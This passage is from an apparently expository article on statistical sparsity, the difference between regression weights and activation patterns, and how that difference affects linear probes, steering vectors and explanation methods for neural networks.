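| Murder rates in US states | 284 | Close to zero |
| US industrial production | 130 | About 23% |
| Returns of individual US stocks | 144 | Intermediate |
| Economic growth across countries | 60 | All |
| Court rulings on government takings of property | 138 | All |
| Returns of the US stock market | 16 | All, but with almost no evidence |

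Only the murder data gave a clearly sparse model, in which one predictor, the square of income, had a nonzero weight 65% of the time. The industrial production result is more relevant to maps. A share of 23% means about 30 predictors, but the data did not determine which 30. Different sets fitted about equally well, and no predictor was consistently left out. When Giannone and colleagues looked only at models with a very small q, some predictors started to stand out. A researcher who assumed sparsity from the start would therefore have seen a clearer pattern than the data supported.

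Giannone and colleagues also tested the method on simulated data with 100 predictors and 200 cases. When all 100 weights were nonzero, their method usually estimated this correctly, while a lasso greatly overestimated the number of zeros. But when the predictors explained only 5% of the target's variance, their method also failed, most often estimating that almost all the weights were zero. A weak signal can thus lead to a sparse estimate even with a method designed not to favour sparsity.

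### The reply

Bruno Fava and Hedibert Lopes argue in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Sparsity* that this method itself favours dense models. A weight of exactly zero and a weight very close to zero fit the data almost equally well, so the method may include a useless predictor and give it a tiny weight. They tested this by adding two columns of random numbers to five of the six datasets. The method should have excluded them, but it often didn't:

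| Dataset | How often the two random predictors had nonzero weights |
|---|---|
| Murder rates | 2% and 4% |
| Industrial production | 12% and 21% |
| Court rulings | 20% and 19% |
| Economic growth | 56% and 55% |
| Stock market returns | 71% and 48% |

For stock market returns, one column of random numbers was the third most frequently included of 18 predictors. Fava and Lopes drew only one pair of random columns for each dataset, so the figures could differ with another pair. Still, a predictor's inclusion in half of the fitted models isn't evidence that it matters.

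They also replaced the normal distribution of the nonzero weights with one that makes very large weights more likely. In the court data, the number of predictors whose weights were nonzero more than half of the time fell from 106 of 138 to 30. For industrial production, it fell to 7 of 130. The estimated sparsity depends heavily on an assumption about the sizes of the nonzero weights, and that assumption is hard to check against the data when those weights are small.

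The reply weakens the claim that economic data are dense, but does not show that they are sparse. Fava and Lopes agree that nobody should assume sparsity without evidence. Their criticism also doesn't affect the comparison of predictions on new data. In that comparison, small models did worse than larger ones in every dataset except the murder data, and choosing a single small model usually did worse than averaging over many. Predicting well doesn't require distinguishing a zero weight from a tiny one, so a larger model's better predictions don't show that each of its predictors matters.

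### Tests of sparsity

If there are more cases than features, researchers can test sparsity by comparing a sparse model with ordinary least squares. Kolesár and colleagues developed two such tests. The first compares the sums of squared errors on the data used for fitting. Least squares always has the smaller sum, partly because it also fits noise. Suppose there are 500 cases, 100 features and noise with variance 1. The sum is about 400 for least squares and about 500 for a sparse model that contains all the relevant features. This difference of about 100 is compatible with sparsity, because the test rejects sparsity only if the difference exceeds about 121. If the sparse model leaves out many weak features that together contribute a variance of 0.1, its sum rises to about 550. The difference is then about 150. The larger errors also raise the limit, but only to about 133, so the test will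 usually reject sparsity.

The second test compares two estimates of one weight, one from least squares and one from a method that assumes sparsity. If sparsity holds, the estimates should differ only as much as the lower precision of least squares can explain. Researchers often report both to show that a least-squares result is robust, but Kolesár and colleagues point out that a large difference is evidence against sparsity.

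In a reanalysis of three social science studies, at least one test rejected sparsity for six of the seven outcomes. For five outcomes, the reanalysis found no coding of the features that made the data compatible with sparsity. One of the studies used the same crime data in which Giannone and colleagues found their only sparse model. The two results need not conflict, because the tests examine whether a few features predict the abortion rate, whose effect on crime was being studied, as well as whether a few predict crime. We don't know how often the tests detect a failure of sparsity, so passing them is weak evidence that the truth is sparse. The tests also concern the model's weights rather than its activation pattern.

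Other tests check only whether any weight in a large group differs from zero. *Adaptive Test Procedure for High Dimensional Regression Coefficient* (2026) notes that the most sensitive test depends on how sparse the effects are, and combines tests suited to different degrees of sparsity. The two truths from the start of this section show why. With 100 cases, the average squared correlation is about 0.020 whether there are 100 weak features or four strong ones, compared with 0.010 if no feature were related to the target. But the largest correlation is typically about 0.34 for the weak features and 0.57 for the strong ones. A test based on the sum of squares would therefore detect both, while a test based on the largest correlation would easily detect the four strong features but could miss the 100 weak ones. A researcher who tests only the largest correlation will mostly discover sparse effects.

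### Five checks on a sparse-looking map

The easiest check is to plot the whole map without a threshold, with an interval for every feature. Showing intervals for only the highlighted features would be more misleading than showing none. In the example with 100 cases, any correlation that passes the threshold has a 95% interval that starts at 0.14 or higher, so all of these intervals miss the true value of 0.10. Across all 100 features, about 95 of the intervals include it. A feature with an estimate of zero has an interval from about −0.20 to 0.20, so the blank areas could contain substantial effects.

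The plot can't prove that a correlation is exactly zero, but with enough data it can show that it is small. Narrowing the interval to ±0.05 takes about 1,500 cases for one feature, or about 4,800 for all 100 intervals to be correct at once 95% of the time. These intervals are for correlations or covariances. The usual formulas don't give valid intervals for lasso weights because they don't account for the lasso's selection of features.

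Next, one can repeat the analysis on a quarter of the data, on half and on all of it, and count the highlighted features each time. The count keeps rising with the sample size for the 100 weak features, as in the first table, but stays at about four for the four strong ones. Cremers and colleagues found the same contrast in simulations, where the share of significant voxels levelled off for localised effects and kept growing for diffuse ones. If the count is still rising at the full sample size, the blank areas are not yet evidence that those features have no effect.

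A rising count doesn't prove that the signal is everywhere, because a large sample also makes tiny artefacts significant. The number of nonzero lasso weights is even harder to interpret. It can't exceed the number of cases, so it can grow simply because the sample does. It can also level off because the lasso tends to keep only one of several correlated features.

The third check is to vary the penalty and compare the maps of all models whose accuracy on new data is about the same. If some are sparse and others dense, the sparsity came from the choice of penalty. The stock market data are an extreme case, where accuracy hardly changed whether the model used one predictor or all 16. If accuracy clearly falls as the model becomes denser, that is evidence for sparse weights, or at least for a few weights much larger than the rest, but not for a sparse activation pattern.

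Refitting the model on resampled data shows whether the same features keep appearing. If all features have the same true correlation, the expected overlap between the maps from two independent samples about equals the chance that a feature passes the threshold. In the first example, that chance is 1% with 100 cases and 88% with 2,000. Cremers and colleagues likewise found that overlap rose with sample size in almost the same way as power to detect true effects. A stricter threshold increased the overlap for localised effects but reduced it for diffuse ones.

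The samples should not share cases. A common method, the bootstrap, draws cases at random from the original sample, with repetition, until the new sample is as large as the old one. It therefore tends to reproduce the original sample's errors. For example, a feature with a true correlation of 0.10 that passed with an estimate of 0.35 will pass again in about 63% of bootstrap samples, but in only 1% of new samples of 100 people. Splitting the data into halves avoids this but makes the samples smaller. Even a stable result can reflect a bias that affects every sample in the same way.

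The most informative check is to run the whole procedure on data with a known dense pattern. To keep the real correlations between features, one can take the recorded features x, generate a random target s that has nothing to do with them, and add a signal with a dense pattern a:

x_new = x + a s.

Apart from sampling error, the covariance of the new features with s is a Var(s), so the true map is known. The analyst then adjusts the strength of a until the model predicts s about as accurately as the original model predicted the real target. Every step, including the choice of penalty and the threshold, must be the same as in the original analysis. Repeating the procedure with a sparse a gives a comparison.

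Suppose the original map highlighted 12 features. If maps with 12 or fewer highlighted features appear in 90% of the dense simulations and 95% of the sparse ones, the original map is almost no evidence of sparsity. If such maps appear in only 1% of the dense simulations, the original map is strong evidence against dense patterns of the kind simulated. A pattern with a few strong entries and many very weak ones could still produce it, so the conclusion should give a threshold for the correlations, for example that few features outside the highlighted area have correlations above 0.05.

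### The bet on sparsity

Giannone and colleagues trace a well-known defence of sparse methods to a statistics textbook's advice to "bet on sparsity". If only a few weights are nonzero, a lasso can find a good model with relatively few cases. If many weights are nonzero and data are scarce, no method can estimate them all accurately, so a researcher who wrongly assumes sparsity loses little.

The argument is sound for estimating a long list of unrelated weights, but its second half is too pessimistic in other cases. A model can predict well without estimating every weight accurately. If the features are correlated, a few combinations of them may contain most of the useful information, and ridge regression can exploit this. In the economic datasets, models with many small weights usually predicted better than sparse ones.

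Some individual weights can also be estimated when the truth is dense. Xiong, Chen and Long (2026), in *Principled Inference in Dense High-Dimensional Linear Models via Local Conditional Sparsity*, assume that each feature depends directly on only a few others, not that few features matter for the target. In the earlier row of voxels, whose correlations fade with distance (0.7, 0.49 and so on), once a voxel's two immediate neighbours are known, the other voxels provide no further information about it. A regression of the target on the voxel and these two neighbours therefore gives the voxel's correct weight on average, even if hundreds of other voxels also have nonzero weights. The omitted voxels only add noise to this estimate. Xiong and colleagues use a lasso to find each feature's neighbours, so their method still relies on sparsity. This sparsity is in the relations between features,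 which researchers can study without targets.

The target covariance needs neither assumption, because researchers estimate each of its entries separately.

When cases are plentiful, assuming sparsity also adds too little precision to justify the risk if the assumption is doubtful. Kolesár and colleagues surveyed widely cited empirical papers that used sparsity-based methods to estimate one effect while adjusting for many other variables. In 62% of them, the number of these variables was less than a fifth of the number of cases. At exactly one fifth, assuming sparsity can usually reduce the standard error of the estimated effect by only about 11%, because the best possible ratio of the standard errors is √(1 − 0.2) ≈ 0.89.

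When features outnumber cases, assuming sparsity can be useful even without much reason to think that the truth is sparse. *Combining Shrinkage and Sparsity in Conjugate Vector Autoregressive Models* (2020) forecasts the US economy with data from 1959 to 2018, for which earlier studies had found mixed evidence of sparsity. Setting some coefficients to zero could still improve on a model that only shrank them. A coefficient that is small but not zero may be so hard to estimate that the forecast is better without it.

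Accurate prediction can't establish that the true activation pattern is sparse. Leaving out a weak feature may reduce prediction error, but on a map, giving it a weight of zero wrongly implies that it is unrelated to the target. If a 12-voxel model predicts as well as any other, a researcher can report that 12 voxels are enough for prediction, but claiming that the signal is confined to those voxels requires evidence about the thousands that the model left out.

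## What does the distinction mean for linear probes of neural networks?

A neural network converts its input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into numbers called activations, one for each unit in each layer. A linear probe is a linear model trained on the activations of one layer to detect a concept, such as whether a sentence is true. The units are the features x, the concept label is the target y, and training the probe doesn't change the network. The probe's weights are the best way to combine the activations to detect the concept, while the concept's activation pattern shows how strongly each unit carries it.

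For a yes-or-no concept, the target covariance is proportional to the difference between the average activations with and without the concept. Machine-learning researchers call this vector the difference of means.

### Monitoring and steering

People use such vectors for monitoring and steering. In monitoring, they take a weighted sum of the activations to find out whether the concept is present. In steering, they add a vector to the activations while the network runs, to change its behaviour.

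The heartbeat example shows why one vector can't do both jobs well. Let s now be the truth of a sentence and d its formality, with variances 1 and 4 as before, and let two units have activations x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d. The weights (1, −1) are perfect for monitoring, since x₁ − x₂ = s. The pattern (1, 0) would be a poor detector because it uses only x₁, whose variance comes mostly from formality.

For steering it is the other way round. Adding the pattern (1, 0) to the activations raises truth by one unit and leaves formality alone. Adding the weights has a side effect, because formality has the pattern (1, 1) and

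(1, −1) = 2·(1, 0) − 1·(1, 1).

This raises truth by two units and lowers formality by one. The probe's output doesn't show the change in formality, because the weights cancel it.

Moving along the weight vector is also the shortest way to change the probe's output. Raising the output by one unit takes a vector of length 0.71 along the weights but 1 along the pattern. So anyone who judges a steering vector by its effect on the same probe will tend to prefer the weights, even if they don't steer the network better.

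Considering the units of measurement leads to the same conclusion. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2025) proves that multiplying one neuron's activations by 1,000 multiplies its entry in the difference of means by 1,000 but divides its weight in an unpenalised logistic regression by 1,000. A vector added to activations should be in the same units as they are, which is true of the pattern but not of the weights.

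The difference of means still includes every average difference between the two sets of examples. If the true sentences in a dataset are also more formal than the false ones, adding the difference of means to the activations will shift them toward formality too. Even a correct pattern shows only where the concept appears in a layer, not which of those activations the later layers use.

### Concept vectors with a known direction

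Pahde and colleagues studied concept activation vectors, which represent a concept as a direction in a layer of a network. Researchers usually get this direction from the weights of a linear classifier, most often a support vector machine, which separates two classes by the widest possible margin. Pahde and colleagues proposed using the difference between the two classes' mean activations instead.

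To find the true direction, they edited images to make versions with and without the concept, and took the difference between the two sets of activations. They did this in three datasets. In photographs of skin lesions (ISIC2019), they printed a timestamp on 1% of the melanomas. In X-rays of children's hands, they brightened 20% of the images in one age group. In FunnyBirds, a dataset of artificial birds, they built ten classes, each defined by a single part, such as a red wing of a certain shape. The networks included vision transformers and several convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters.

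In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, and for all three datasets, the difference of means had a higher average cosine with the true directions than the weights did. But the weights were better at separating images with the concept from images without it. When Pahde and colleagues mislabelled some images on purpose, the weights quickly moved away from the true direction and the difference of means did not. This is expected, since random label errors mainly shorten the target covariance.

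The alignment result is less impressive than it looks, because the scoring method almost guarantees that the difference of means will win. The vector with the highest average cosine to the individual differences is their average after each is scaled to length one. If every image appeared in both versions, the difference of means would be the unscaled average of the same differences. The experiment does show that probe weights miss the direction of a concept in real networks as well as in toy examples.

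A better test is whether the vector is useful for something else. Pahde and colleagues let the networks learn the timestamp or the brightness as a shortcut to the answer, then tried to remove the shortcut. Their method trains the network further with the added penalty

(∇f · h)²,

where h is the concept vector and ∇f · h is the rate at which the network's output changes as the activations move along h. If h points the wrong way, the training suppresses the wrong thing. The table gives the accuracy on test images that all contain the artefact. The columns for weights give the best of four kinds of linear model, chosen after the fact, which favours the weights.

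| Network | X-rays: uncorrected | Weights | Difference of means | Skin lesions: uncorrected | Weights | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.46 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Vision transformer | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The gain is very large for VGG16 on skin lesions, though accuracy on clean images fell by two percentage points. It is between zero and five points in the other convolutional networks and practically zero in the vision transformer. Pahde and colleagues also tried to remove sticking plasters, an artefact already present in the original skin photographs. There the difference of means was at most one point more accurate than the best weights. It left the vision transformer more sensitive to plasters than any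 other vector did, and more sensitive than it was without correction. So the evidence supports the difference of means mainly for convolutional networks with a strong artificial shortcut.

Researchers also use concept vectors to test whether a network depends on a concept. The test, called TCAV, computes ∇f · h for each image that contains the concept, where h is the concept vector, and reports the share of positive values. A share of 0.5 suggests no influence. If a model has the weights (1, −1) and the concept has the pattern (1, 1), adding the concept doesn't change the output, and using the pattern as h correctly gives a product of zero. Pahde and colleagues found that when they used a probe's weights as h, the result depended on the direction of an unrelated disturbance. In the bird images, where the networks had to use the defining part, the difference of means gave the most extreme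 score possible for VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, while the weights gave a less extreme score. For ResNet18, every vector gave a perfect score.

Pahde and colleagues recommend the weights when the task is to decide whether a concept is present.

### Detection and steering in language models

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared vectors for detection and steering in two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, at two layers each. It used 500 concepts per layer, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Another language model wrote the examples, including 72 training passages with each concept and 72 without. The paper measured detection by the AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing. For steering, a language model rated the generated text from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept, followed the user's instruction, and was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings,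 which is low if any of them is low. The paper tuned the strength of each steering vector separately for each concept and scaled the vectors below to the same length, so the scores reflect their directions.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Probe weights | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1, trained to detect and steer at once | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
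| Sparse-autoencoder feature, chosen by how well it detects | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Asking the model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |

(A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of learned features, only a few of which are active at once.)

The difference of means steered better than the probe's weights at all four layers, as expected from the argument about side effects. The two rows for sparse autoencoders also support this, since choosing a feature by its detection score greatly improved detection but did not improve steering.

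The tie in detection is more surprising, since the best weights can't be worse than the pattern at detection. But estimating weights takes far more data than estimating averages, and the probe had only 144 passages for layers of 2,304 or 3,584 units. The test was also harder than the training, because it included passages that used a related word in a different sense. Weights that cancel the disturbances in one set of passages may not cancel those in another. At the deepest layer tested, the probe scored higher, at 0.942 against 0.921.

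The difference of means is still a weak steering method. It scored 0.239 out of 2, less than half the score of ReFT-r1 and about a quarter of the score for a written instruction. ReFT-r1 also adds a single vector, but its training rewards vectors that make the model produce text with the concept. This suggests that the difference of means does worse largely because it lacks information about how later layers respond.

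Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked at the individual cases behind such averages. Braun tested Llama 2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of two-choice questions, each set covering one behaviour or attitude. Each steering vector was the difference of means from 250 pairs of answers, one showing the behaviour and one not. Steering made the desired answer less likely on about a third of the test questions, ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour.

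Steering worked best for behaviours where the differences within individual pairs pointed in similar directions. For the most steerable behaviours, the individual differences were about twice as long as their mean vector. For the least steerable, they were more than four times as long, so most of each difference cancelled out in the average. A difference of means can always be computed, even when it describes hardly any of the individual pairs.

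Braun also trained logistic regression and linear discriminant analysis on the same activations, but only to measure how well the two kinds of answer separate along each direction. For behaviours that were hard to steer, the answers overlapped along the difference of means, while discriminant analysis separated them completely. This does not show that the behaviours are detectable, because Braun measured the separation on the 1,000 activations used for training. Each activation has 4,096 entries, so a linear model could separate even randomly labelled answers. Testing on held-out answers would show whether these behaviours can be detected despite being hard to steer.

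A concept may not have a single true pattern. Braun computed the difference of means from seven kinds of prompt, some with instructions or examples added. For the same behaviour, the resulting vectors had cosines between 0.07 and 0.86, so some were almost perpendicular. The vectors differed partly because some prompts already contained the answer and others stopped just before it, and the network computes different things at those two points. No kind of prompt produced vectors that steered clearly better than the others on average. A difference of means is always the pattern of a particular contrast between two sets of inputs, and a phrase like "the truth direction" doesn't specify which contrast was used.

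### What an accurate probe establishes

A probe can be accurate even when the concept it recovers makes up very little of the activity, though people often take an accurate probe as evidence that a network represents the concept along a direction of its own. Suppose that a layer has 1,000 units, and each unit's activation is 0.1s plus independent noise with variance 1, where s is a concept with variance 1. By averaging over the units to reduce the noise, a probe can recover 91% of the variance of s, even though s accounts for only 1% of the variance of the activations.

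Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) measure both numbers in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* For the second, which they call reverse predictivity, they regress the activations on the recorded factors and compute the share of the activations' total variance that the regression explains. This regression is the forward model, and its coefficients are the factors' activation patterns, estimated jointly from recorded targets.

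They drew 10,000 scenes in each of two visual styles, with known positions for four people and two animals, and showed them to DINOv3, a vision transformer trained on images without labels. Probes recovered the 12 position coordinates from the activations with an average R² of 0.88, but the positions explained only 18% of the variance of the activations.

An untrained network with random weights is the natural comparison, because a linear model can approximate almost any smooth target if it has enough random nonlinear features. For the untrained version of DINOv3, probes reached an R² of 0.33 with a fixed ridge penalty and 0.66 with a penalty chosen by cross-validation. The fixed penalty reduced R² more for the untrained network because its activations vary less. The positions explained 2% of the variance of the untrained network's activations. Training raised the probe's R² by a third and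 the share of variance explained by the positions about ninefold.

Probe accuracy and the explained share can move in opposite directions. From the smallest to the largest of three DINOv3 models, the probes' R² rose from 0.855 to 0.914 while the explained share fell from 0.257 to 0.169. On two other image datasets, the trained network had more accurate probes than the untrained one but a lower explained share.

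Since 12 factors can't explain more variance than the 12 largest principal components do, Kutluozen and colleagues also divide by that maximum. In one of the two styles, the trained network reached 35% of the maximum and the untrained one 5%. In the 1,000-unit example, dividing by the maximum raises the score for s from 1% to 91%, which correctly reflects that s is the strongest single direction in the layer. But if the units also carry an unrelated concept at twice the strength, along a perpendicular pattern, the score for s drops to 24%, even though s is just as linear and a probe for it works exactly as well as before.

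A low score therefore doesn't show that a representation is nonlinear. Kutluozen and colleagues use a strict definition, under which the chosen factors must dominate the activity, and they acknowledge that factors along weak or shared directions score low. Their result still matters for recovery, because one can estimate a pattern for any concept that covaries with the activations, even in a network that has learned nothing. Finding a pattern is therefore no evidence that training produced it. Comparing the share of variance with that in an untrained network is a better guide.

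Probes trained on one visual style were less accurate on the other. The correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 for the trained network and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the untrained one. Some of the directions evidently carry over to the other style, but a probe's accuracy within one style overstates how well it will do on another.

### A short list of features

Single units are hard to interpret, so some people train probes on the features of a sparse autoencoder, which come with short descriptions. An L1 penalty sets most of the probe's weights to zero, leaving a ranked list of features that is easy to read.

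One example is a probe for the concept "AI and computers" in Gemma 2 2B. Its builder wrote 64 pairs of sentences, such as "Neural networks learn patterns from data" and "Students learn patterns from textbooks". The builder kept the 2,000 features, out of about 16,000, that differed most clearly between the two sides of the pairs, then fitted an elastic net. Cross-validation selected a pure L1 penalty. The resulting probe used 82 features and was 100% accurate on the training sentences and 88.5% accurate on the other sentences.

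The largest weight, 0.047, belongs to a feature described as references to innovation and technology development. Features for fortune cookies and for emotional relationships have weights of about −0.016. The builder summed up the list by saying that AI is technology plus code, minus emotions and superstitions.

The penalty keeps this list short, so its length doesn't show how many features the model uses to represent AI. The accuracy figures imply 26 held-out sentences, 23 of them classified correctly, which leaves about 102 for training. A lasso can't keep more features than it has training sentences, however many features respond to the concept. The feature described as references to artificial intelligence ranks only twelfth, with a weight of 0.013. It could be a weak sign of the concept, or a strong one that other features on the list make redundant.

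Computing the pattern would help to tell these cases apart. This means subtracting each feature's average activation on the sentences about people from its average on the sentences about AI, and putting an interval around the difference. If the fortune-cookie feature is more active in the sentences about people, its negative weight means roughly what it seems to mean. If there is no difference, the feature may be a suppressor that corrects for something in the technology features, or its weight may be an accident of a small sample. The same calculation for the thousands of features with zero weight would show whether the concept involves only 82. The first step of the procedure already compared each feature between the two sets of sentences, so most of the necessary information was available before the penalty removed it.

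The distinction also matters for editing. The builder suggests deleting features that look wrong or flipping their signs. In the heartbeat example, deleting the suppressor lowers the correlation between output and signal from 1 to 0.45, and flipping its sign lowers the correlation to 0.24.

The builder then turned the list into a steering vector by adding up the features' decoder directions, each multiplied by the feature's weight. (A decoder direction is the vector that a feature contributes to the activations when it is active.) This is the right way to convert a pattern, but not weights. If the activations are approximately Df, where f lists the features and the columns of D are their decoder directions, then

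Cov(x, y) ≈ D · Cov(f, y).

The sum would approximately equal the difference of means in the original activations if it used differences of means, but it has no such meaning when it uses the weights. When the builder subtracted a large multiple of the vector, the model described itself as "a woman of the sea". This is weak evidence for the formula, even though removing technology appears to leave emotion, because a change that large could produce strange text in almost any direction. The example also has no comparison with a random vector of the same length.

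### From linear probes to nonlinear networks

A probe is linear even if the network isn't, so the formula for a linear model's activation pattern applies to it directly. Explaining the network's own output in terms of its inputs is harder, because no single weight vector describes how the output depends on the inputs.

PatternNet, which Kindermans and colleagues introduced in 2017, applies the formula to one neuron at a time. Many neurons compute a weighted sum and pass it on only if it is positive, so their weights need to cancel disturbances only in the inputs that give a positive sum. Kindermans and colleagues therefore estimated one pattern for those inputs and another for the rest. To explain an image, PatternNet works backwards from the output to the pixels, as in computing a gradient, but replaces each neuron's weights with its pattern for positive sums. A variant called PatternAttribution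 uses the product of weight and pattern, which measures how much each input contributes.

Kindermans and colleagues tested the patterns on VGG16 with ImageNet photographs. They subtracted each neuron's estimated signal from its input and checked how well a linear model could still predict the neuron's output from what was left. In the higher layers, using the weights as the signal direction removed little more information about the output than using a random direction. The ordinary linear pattern did well in the convolutional layers, and the two-part pattern was best in the final layers.

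A second test replaced image patches with their average colour, starting with the patches each method ranked most important, and measured how fast the network lost confidence. The two-part pattern was best by a wide margin. The ordinary linear pattern did worse than the weights and beat only a random order. This test measures faithfulness to the model, and a pattern need not be faithful in that sense. Still, replacing weights with linear patterns throughout a deep network evidently isn't enough. Gjølbye and colleagues add that PatternNet has since shown weaknesses on a benchmark of nonlinear problems with suppressors.

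Their own method, PatternLocal, explains one prediction at a time and doesn't need access to individual neurons. It has three steps.

1. Fit a linear model, with weights w, that approximates the network near the input in question, as LIME does.
2. Compute this linear model's output ỹ = wᵀx for the training data, giving more influence to cases near the input.
3. Regress each feature on ỹ with the same influence. With a ridge penalty λ, the result is Cov(x, ỹ)/(Var(ỹ) + λ), the usual formula with weighted averages and a penalty.

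Gjølbye and colleagues use the linear model's output instead of the recorded label because they want to explain the network and not just the task.

Their toy problem has three features,

x₁ = s₁ + d,  x₂ = s₂ − d,  x₃ = d,

and the class depends on whether s₁ and s₂ have the same sign. No linear model can solve this. At a point where s₁ = 2 and s₂ = 1, the local weights are proportional to (1, 2, 1), so the suppressor x₃ looks as important as x₁. Multiplying by the covariance matrix gives a pattern proportional to (1, 2, 0).

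However, the derivation uses the ordinary covariances between features, which hold only if the neighbourhood is wide. Within a small round neighbourhood, the features are almost uncorrelated, and the pattern approaches the weights. If s₁, s₂ and d are normal with variance 1 and the influence of a case falls off as a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the suppressor's entry in the pattern is still 18% of the largest one. With a standard deviation of 3, it is 4%. A wider neighbourhood removes suppressors more completely but follows the network less closely.

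For a larger test, Gjølbye and colleagues used images of 64 × 64 pixels in which the class depends on small block figures. In one task, the figures stay in place and the class depends on the combination of their signs. In another, they move and rotate. PatternLocal matched the true figures better than LIME and the other explanation methods in both tasks. But when the figures moved over smoothed noise, which contains suppressors, PatternLocal was no better than two simple edge detectors, and sometimes worse. Edge detectors ignore the network, but they can find the figures by their sharp outlines. The detectors failed on examples from a second dataset, brain scans with artificial lesions that lack clear edges, where PatternLocal appeared to follow the lesions better than LIME did.

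Gjølbye and colleagues tuned each method's settings on separate images by comparing the maps it produced with the true ones. With real data the true maps are unknown, so the width of the neighbourhood has to be chosen another way. PatternLocal also needs enough training cases near each input, and each feature has to mean the same thing in all of them. The second requirement is reasonable for aligned brain scans, but not for ordinary photographs, where a given pixel may show an eye in one picture and the sky in the next.
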